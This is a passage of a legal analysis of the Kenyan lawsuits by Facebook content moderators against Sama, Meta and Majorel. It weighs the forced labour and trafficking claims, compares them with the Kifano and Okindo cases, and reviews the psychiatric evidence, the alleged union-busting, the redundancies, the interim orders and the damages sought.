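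Other moderators were refugees who relied on Sama to keep their papers valid. The Ethiopians among them said they would be in particular danger at home because they had removed posts by warlords and propagandists who might want revenge.

The moderators can argue that losing the right to live in Kenya is a loss of "rights or privileges" under the Employment Act, and that a manager need not threaten deportation aloud if everyone knows that dismissal leads to it. *Siliadin v France* (2005) offers some support. A Togolese girl had worked for a family in Paris while in France unlawfully, and the European Court of Human Rights held that her fear of arrest was equivalent to the threat of a penalty. But she was a child, the family had taken her passport, and they paid her almost nothing.

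Many countries tie work permits to a particular job, and if that alone made work forced labour, a great many ordinary migrant workers would be doing it. The state, rather than the employer, also decides what happens to someone whose permit ends. So the moderators probably need evidence that Sama used their immigration status to keep them working. Lemma's expired card is the best example so far, since it made her more dependent on Sama. But the moderators themselves blamed the expired papers on Sama's negligence, which does not amount to a threat.

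Sama can also point to its terms on travel home. Alwala said that foreign employees' contracts entitled them to help with the journey, and Gebrekidan's offer included a return ticket every year for her annual leave. It is difficult to argue that an employer is holding workers captive when it pays for them to go home once a year. This defence is much stronger against a South African's claim than against that of an Ethiopian who cannot safely return.

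These differences are a problem for the Motaung petition, which was brought on behalf of all current and former moderators. Kenyans needed no work permit. Motaung could go home, and one of his complaints is that he was "forced to leave Kenya" after his dismissal. Refugees and people like Lemma whose home countries became dangerous while they were in Nairobi probably have the strongest forced labour claims, and a court could accept only theirs.

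The companies will probably also point out that the moderators in the Arendse case went to court to keep their jobs, and that Lemma applied to do the same work for Majorel. Gebrekidan said colleagues who badly needed psychiatric care kept coming to work because they needed the money to survive. That is plausible, but needing a wage is not normally a penalty. Showing that Sama picked people because they were desperate, as the Motaung petition alleges, would help the moderators more. Abusing someone's vulnerability is one of the means of trafficking, though the moderators would still have to prove exploitation.

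### What Kenyan courts have required in other cases

The Employment and Labour Relations Court has recently decided several claims by Kenyans whom recruiters sent abroad. Pauline Kifano won hers in *Kifano v Loivin Limited & 4 others* (2024). She was selling SIM cards in Nairobi in April 2019, the month Sama recruited Lemma, when a woman from the recruitment company Loivin promised to find her a job abroad. The company told her she would earn 40,000 Kenyan shillings a month as a supermarket cashier in Saudi Arabia.

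Kifano instead had to clean and serve in two homes, one with eight people and the other with twelve, from 3 am to 10 pm every day without pay. A Saudi agency took her passport, and when she asked to go home, her boss said he had bought her for 14,000 US dollars. She escaped after about ten weeks, but the police arrested her for travelling without a male guardian's permission. She got home after her lawyer paid 68,100 shillings for her release.

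Justice D. K. Njagi Marete declared that Loivin and its director had subjected her to slavery, servitude and forced labour, mostly because he concluded from an e-mail demanding the 68,100 shillings that the company controlled her travel, work and release. Loivin had also failed to produce a written foreign contract, a security bond or proof that it had registered as an employment agency. Marete cleared two employees and a former director because they did not have that control.

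He awarded her 4,217,750 shillings, made up of 4 million in damages, three months' wages and her travel costs. One of the men she sued objected that she had not pursued criminal charges, but she still won. Kifano's lawyers had set out the three elements of trafficking, but Marete did not apply them one by one or discuss what counts as a penalty, which was hardly necessary given the evidence of a ransom demand.

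Marete remarked that an agent who uses fraud or deception can be sued even when everyone knows whom it is acting for. Sama could therefore be liable for deceiving recruits even if a court decides that it was only Meta's agent.

In *Okindo v Gratify Solutions International Ltd & 3 others* (2025), the Employment and Labour Relations Court ruled against Okindo, who has a diploma in mass communication. He said Gratify had promised him a customer service job in Bangkok paying 150,000 shillings a month. He flew there in December 2024, and says drivers then took him to a river and put him on a boat to Myanmar. He described a guarded compound where he had to run online scams for up to 20 hours a day, and managers gave him electric shocks and wanted 4,000 US dollars to let him go. Gratify's owners said they ran a cybercafe and that the money he had sent them repaid a loan.

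Justice Hellen Wasilwa noted that they had no evidence of any loan. But she found no proof that they were "solely behind" his travel, and thought his story was inconsistent with his documents. She dismissed the petition and asked the police to investigate.

Wasilwa's reasoning has problems. Trafficking often involves a chain of people, so a recruiter could be guilty without being *solely* responsible for a journey. She also wrote that Okindo had admitted that Thailand deported him when his visa expired. But according to her own summary of the evidence, he said the military had rescued him, and Gratify's side suggested he had been deported.

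Less than a month later, another judge, Ongaya, reached the opposite result about the same company. Nation's *Kenyan trafficked to Myanmar wins case against fake recruitment agency* reported that the court had held Gratify and its directors liable for trafficking Haron Nyakang'o, a student who left Nairobi for Bangkok on the same day as Okindo. The court awarded him Ksh.5 million, according to Chebet (2025) in *Court awards Ksh.5 million to Kenyan student trafficked into Myanmar cyber-scam network*. The evidence in the two cases may have differed, but the results suggest that these claims depend heavily on how the judge reads the evidence.

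| | Lemma | Kifano | Okindo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job promised | Call centre agent in Nairobi | Cashier in Saudi Arabia | Customer service in Bangkok |
| Work she or he describes | Content moderation | Unpaid domestic work | Online scams in Myanmar |
| Passport | No recorded claim that anyone took it | Taken | Taken |
| Obstacle to leaving | Immigration status, danger at home | Payment of KSh 68,100 | Payment of US$4,000 |
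| Recruiter's involvement | Sama admits it | Proved by e-mails and texts | Not proved |
| Outcome | Undecided | KSh 4,217,750 | Dismissed |

The moderators are in a better position than Okindo on the point that defeated him, because Sama admits recruiting them. But Kifano and Okindo both described being held captive, with a price for their release. Sama paid Lemma for office work, and she lived in a city where she could see a doctor and apply for other jobs. Her claim could still succeed, because the definition of forced labour does not require physical confinement, but a judge would have to go well beyond the facts of *Kifano* to accept it.

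### Where the petitions raise the claim

The Motaung petition seeks a declaration that the companies violated Articles 25 and 30, among others, as Kenya's Court of Appeal recorded in 2024. Neither article appears in the Arendse petition's heading or in the declaration it seeks. The heading, which Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court reproduced in April 2023, also omits the Counter-Trafficking in Persons Act and the Forced Labour Convention. It cites sections 3 and 5 of the Employment Act but not section 4, which bans forced labour. It does cite two conventions on migrant workers, the convention against torture, and the constitutional rights to dignity and security of the person.

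Kenyan courts have held since *Anarita Karimi Njeru* (1979) that a petitioner must state with reasonable precision which provisions the other side has violated, and how. The Arendse moderators can use the evidence about recruitment to support their claims about dignity and fair labour practices, but they would probably need to amend their petition before a judge could declare their work forced labour.

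Lemma, who gives the best account of deceptive recruitment, is a petitioner in the Arendse case, which does not plead trafficking. As a former moderator, she also belongs to the group Motaung claims to represent, and his lawyers could call her as a witness. This may be easier to arrange now that the labour court is handling the petitions together.

In 2023, Sama argued that complaints about its hiring practices should be struck out of the Arendse petition because they were already before the court in the Motaung petition. Ongaya disagreed, holding that the later dispute was separate and would need its own hearing whatever happened to Motaung's.

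The rulings of 2023 and 2024 did not decide whether Sama trafficked anyone or used forced labour. Ongaya recounted Lemma's recruitment in detail but made no finding on it. He ordered Meta and Sama to regularise the foreign moderators' immigration status and "at all costs protect them from deportation". Compliance would have reduced the dependence at the centre of the forced labour claim. The Court of Appeal set the order aside in September 2024 with the rest of his ruling.

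## Did working conditions, union-busting and dismissals violate the Constitution?

A moderator who was free to leave can still claim that the job violated her rights, and most of each petition makes claims of this kind. The petitions allege that the work made people ill, that Sama sacked Motaung for organising, and that the companies later got rid of everyone else because he had sued. There is now substantial evidence that the work harmed people, although no court has tested it. The evidence of retaliation is weaker, and consists mostly of the timing and Sama's inconsistent explanations.

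### The rights the moderators rely on

These claims rest mainly on Article 41 of the Constitution, which protects the right to fair labour practices, including fair pay, reasonable conditions, joining a union and striking. In his June 2023 ruling, Justice Ongaya divided this right into the duties of an employer, found mostly in the Employment Act, and the duties of whoever owns the work or workplace, found mostly in the Occupational Safety and Health Act. The second set could bind Meta even if the trial judge finds that it employed nobody in Nairobi.

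The heading of the Arendse petition, which Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court reproduced, lists several other rights. Article 43 covers the right to the highest attainable standard of health, and gives the moderators a basis for seeking treatment after their jobs ended. Article 28, on dignity, covers degrading treatment that broke no rule about pay or hours. The moderators need Article 27, on equality, for their complaints about unequal pay and blacklisting. Article 33 protects expression, which matters because of the non-disclosure agreements. Article 36 protects association generally, so it could cover workers who had organised but not yet formed a union.

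### Conditions in the Nairobi office

Gebrekidan reviewed posts in Amharic and Tigrinya, many of them videos of killings and mutilated bodies from the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region. The first time she saw a killing on live video, she stood up and screamed without realising it. Her team leader sent her to a counsellor, but she says the counsellors could do little except nod and listen. She reports chronic migraines and insomnia.

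Sama disputed much of what she and the other moderators said about the support available, according to Kenya Law's text of the June 2023 ruling.

| | Moderators | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks | One hour a day in total; bathroom visits counted as time away from work | An hour for lunch, two 15-minute tea breaks, bathroom visits at any time |
| Speed | Counted towards performance scores | Not a ground for discipline or dismissal |
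| Counselling | In groups, with no psychiatrists; staff could not discuss the nature of the work | Accredited counsellors at all hours, with a session every two weeks |
| Insurance | No mental health cover, and too little for outpatient care | Mental health covered, up to KSh 1 million for inpatients and KSh 50,000 for outpatients |
| Image filters | Slowed them down and caused mistakes that cost them marks | Moderators could blur, mute or remove colour |

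Records could settle several of these disputes. The insurance policy will show whether it covered psychiatric treatment, and Meta's software may have recorded how often people used the filters. The outpatient limit matters more than the inpatient one because most therapy takes place outside hospital. At KSh 50,000 a year, it would have been less than one month of Gebrekidan's gross pay.

Both sides could be right about the filters. A Meta spokesperson made the same point as Sama in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024), saying that moderators could make graphic content appear blurred or in black and white. But a filter offers little protection if using it lowers a moderator's score and therefore her pay.

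According to Muthoni, the moderators say they earned about $2.20 an hour, while moderators in other countries earned $18 to $20. The lower figure is plausible, because Silicon UK's *Meta Lawsuit Settlement Talks Collapse In Kenya* converted a monthly salary of 60,000 shillings to $414, or roughly $2.40 an hour for a 40-hour week. For Gebrekidan, a third of that salary was an allowance for working outside her own country.

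The moderators will find it difficult to show that this gap violates Article 27. If Sama was their only employer, they would be comparing their pay with that of another company's staff. If Meta employed them, it could still point to differences in local wages and living costs. The Motaung petition also alleges unpaid overtime, unexplained deductions and double taxation. Payslips might prove these more ordinary claims.

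### Was the work "inherently hazardous"?

Ongaya applied workplace-safety law to mental health. The Occupational Safety and Health Act counts injury to health as bodily injury and makes the "occupier" of a workplace, which can include an employer, responsible for safety there. It also provides for medical surveillance, a planned programme of examinations for people in risky work. Ongaya reasoned that Meta owned and occupied the digital workspace in which the moderators worked, so the Act bound both Meta and Sama.

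He then held that the work was inherently hazardous and had already made some moderators mentally ill. He acknowledged that the medical examination rules, which date from 2005, list specific hazards and were not written with digital work in mind. But he said officials' failure to update the list should not leave moderators without a remedy. He ordered government bodies to review the law and report back.

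Extending the Act to software seems defensible, since its definition of a workplace includes any "thing" at or in which a person works. Ongaya's treatment of the evidence was weaker. He said that Sama agreed the work was hazardous, citing the counsellors it had provided and its promise of a year of support after the redundancies. But Sama had sworn that any illness was not caused by the job, and an employer can offer counselling as a precaution without admitting that anyone is ill.

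The only medical record he cited was a letter from a psychiatrist, Dr Pius Kigamwa, who diagnosed Lemma with insomnia in October 2021. He linked it to her changing hours of sleep and recommended day shifts while she recovered. Lemma says Sama made no substantial change. Sama says she asked for only one week of day shifts and got it. The letter is useful evidence about shift work, but it doesn't show that the videos made her ill.

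### The psychiatric reports of 2024

The moderators' lawyers filed much stronger evidence on 4 December 2024. Dr Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, had assessed 144 of the 185 people in the claim. According to Stockwell, he classed 81 per cent of them (about 117 people) as having severe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* lists the other diagnoses as generalised anxiety disorder and major depressive disorder.

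The Standard's wording could be read to mean that more than 140 people had severe PTSD, which overstates the number. Martha Dark of Foxglove said the work had traumatised "100 percent of hundreds of former moderators tested". Kanyanya did not test hundreds, and Dark's percentage can only be right if it includes milder cases.

The 144 were volunteers, and the people who felt worst may have been the most willing to come forward. But even if all 41 of the others were healthy, about 63 per cent of the whole group would still have severe PTSD.

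Causation is harder to establish. The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety* reports that Kanyanya saw the moderators about a year after they had stopped moderating. By then they had lost their jobs, and many had gone months without pay. Some were war refugees. There was no comparison group of, say, Ethiopian refugees in Nairobi who had never moderated Facebook, and the press accounts mention no records of the moderators' health before they joined.

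Some of the moderators' symptoms relate directly to the work, which helps their case. One moderator had nightmares about content they had reviewed, and another developed a fear of dotted patterns after seeing maggots in a decomposing hand. Sama also checked new recruits for resilience, and if those checks were any good, the company will find it awkward to argue that large numbers of recruits were already seriously ill.

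On the constitutional claim, a court would probably ask whether the companies took reasonable precautions, since someone has to review these videos. Proof that the job caused PTSD would not settle the claim, so the disputes over counselling, filters and speed matter more than the exact number of diagnoses.

### The Alliance and Motaung's dismissal

In 2019, Motaung and some colleagues formed The Alliance. They wanted it to become a union that could press for better conditions, full and regular wages, and more health cover. According to Nzili & Sumbi Advocates, the companies responded with threats and intimidation, and Sama then dismissed Motaung. Nairobi Law Monthly's report on the letter of demand that preceded his petition says he lost his job for organising a strike over pay and conditions.

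Sama accuses Motaung of bullying and coercing colleagues. In a formal response, it maintains that his dismissal was lawful and that he could not sue on behalf of a group of people he had not named. The response appears to date from 16 May 2022, six days after he filed his petition. Kenya Law's text of the 2024 appeal judgment describes it as an answer to the Arendse petition, but that petition was filed ten months later.

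The two sides may be describing the same events, since an organiser urging reluctant colleagues to strike could look like a bully to a manager, and perhaps to some of the colleagues. The trial judge will need to know what Motaung said to them and whether anyone complained before Sama learned of The Alliance. Under the Employment Act, Sama must justify its reason for dismissing him. But Kenyan law generally protects strikers only after conciliation has failed and the union has given seven days' notice, so Sama may argue that the strike was unlawful even if forming the group was lawful.

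No court has ruled on why Sama dismissed him or whether it was entitled to.

He also wants an order requiring the companies to display a notice that moderators may unionise and speak about their conditions. The notice would do little in an office where no one moderates Facebook any more. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks legal cases against companies, reports that more than 150 other moderators working for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI later formed a union, in May 2023.

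The petitioners also say that Sama warned them not to discuss working conditions after Motaung sued, and that it made redundancy payments conditional on a promise not to disparage the company. Sama denied gagging anyone. It said it had e-mailed staff about a court order against discussing the case in the press, and had asked them to send media inquiries to its office. A ban on revealing users' private posts is easy to justify, but a ban on a traumatised moderator telling her counsellor what she has seen, if Sama imposed one, is much harder to justify.

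### Were the redundancies a sham?

On 10 January 2023, Sama told its roughly 260 moderators that it was closing its moderation business to concentrate on annotating images for AI systems. It offered severance pay of 15 days' salary for each year of service, an extra month's salary and a flight home for foreigners.

The moderators call the redundancies a sham. They say that after Motaung sued in May 2022, managers became hostile, dismissed people for minor infractions and moved others to monthly contracts. The redundancies came eight months after his petition. The moderators also point out that Sama told the labour office it had lost its contracts, but told staff it had chosen to change direction.

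These two explanations could both be true, since a company that loses its only moderation client may well move to other work. But the difference affects who is responsible. If Meta ended the relationship because of the lawsuit, the case for retaliation is mainly against Meta. If Sama left because moderation was not its core business, the lawsuit may have played no part in its decision.

Lemma's theory is that Meta cut ties with Sama over Motaung's case and that the moderators were "collateral damage". This isn't quite the same as saying the companies dismissed 260 people to punish them. Section 46 of the Employment Act makes it unfair to dismiss an employee for bringing a complaint or a lawsuit. The moderators would have to persuade the judge that this covers people who lost their jobs because of a former colleague's lawsuit, perhaps on the ground that he was suing on their behalf too.

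The complaint about procedure may be easier to win. Sama says it held four consultation meetings, but it sent the termination notices on 8 February, before the last two, so it is doubtful that those two could have changed anything. Sama replies that it invited employees to suggest alternatives at the first meeting, and that it did not need criteria for choosing whom to dismiss because it was abolishing every moderator's job.

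Ongaya provisionally sided with the moderators. He reasoned that redundancy requires a worker's services to have become superfluous, and Facebook still needed moderators. He also thought Sama's reasons were inconsistent. His first point depends on his finding that Meta was the principal employer. If Sama was the only employer, the work had ended, and the moderators would need to rely on the inconsistency, the procedure or the retaliation claim.

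### The alleged blacklist

Meta's new contractor, Majorel, needed people to do the same work. The moderators allege that Meta told it not to hire anyone from Sama, and that some applicants learned they had been rejected for having worked there. Majorel replied that it chose its own staff and had nothing to do with Motaung's lawsuit. It also said the e-mail Lemma produced merely acknowledged her application.

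Ongaya ordered Meta and Majorel not to reject qualified people for having worked through Sama, but he did not find that they had done so. He thought the order only restated the law and that Majorel hardly opposed it. To prove a blacklist, the moderators probably need an instruction from Meta, a rejection that cites their work through Sama, or figures showing that Majorel turned away experienced Sama staff while hiring less qualified people.

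### The interim orders and the failed talks

Ongaya's orders of 2 June 2023 were meant to last until the trial. They stopped the redundancies, extended contracts that were about to expire, and prohibited retaliation against anyone over the petition. The orders also protected foreign moderators from deportation and required Meta and Sama to provide proper medical and psychiatric care in place of "wellness counselling". Meta could use Majorel only if the existing moderators kept their jobs.

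The moderators remained unpaid despite the orders. Foxglove's *Back to court* says they had gone four months without wages when mediation began in August, and that one of them had attempted suicide. Africanews (2023) reports that Hellen Apiyo, a labour ministry official, was to mediate alongside Willy Mutunga, and that the case would return to court if the talks failed.

The talks collapsed in October. *Kenya: Facebook parent Meta not in contempt* (Deutsche Welle, 2023) says the moderators rejected an offer as too low. According to a Foxglove statement carried by VOA, the moderators told the court that Meta and Sama had made little attempt to address their main complaints. The companies' lawyers said they had thought the talks were going well until the moderators' lawyer wrote to protest. Justice Nduma called the collapse a "missed opportunity".

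In December 2023, Nduma refused to find the companies in contempt over the unpaid wages. Reuters reported him as saying that they "did various things which they thought were lawful". His refusal does not mean they had complied with the orders or owed no wages. SowetanLIVE (2023) reports that he gave Mutemi 45 days to amend the contempt application and said the main case would have priority if the parties did not settle.

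Majorel also complained about the orders. Its lawyer told the appeal judges that it had been unable to moderate content and had made over 200 of its own staff redundant in December 2023. In September 2024, the Court of Appeal set aside all of Ongaya's orders because he had decided disputed facts before trial. It left open whether the redundancies were lawful and whether the work had made anyone ill. The moderators lost the order for psychiatric care less than three months before they filed Kanyanya's reports.

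### How much money are the moderators asking for?

Published figures for the Arendse claim differ enormously. The figure of KSh 1 million per moderator in the appeal judgment comes from Majorel's lawyer, who was arguing that money would be an adequate remedy. It may cover only one of the several headings under which the petition sought damages. Silicon UK gives the total claim as $1.6 billion, which would be about $8.7 million (over KSh 1.2 billion) for each of 184 people.

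Extra headings can hardly explain a more than thousandfold difference. Someone may have written "billion" instead of "million", since KSh 1 million each for 184 people was about $1.3 million at the time, but no source confirms this.

The 185 moderators now seek KSh 140 million each in their amended petition, or KSh 25.9 billion in all (about $200 million in late 2024), according to The Citizen. Each claim includes KSh 50 million for mental distress, KSh 20 million for unfair labour practices (including alleged forced labour) and KSh 10 million for discrimination. The migrants among them also seek a declaration that the companies trafficked them for forced labour, which the original Arendse petition did not include.

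Kenyan courts have rarely awarded an individual anything like KSh 140 million. Ongaya's ruling mentions earlier awards of KSh 1.5 million to 2 million for torture and unlawful detention lasting one to two weeks. The moderators can argue that an illness lasting decades costs more to treat, but they would need evidence of those costs, and even a complete victory could bring each of them much less than KSh 140 million.
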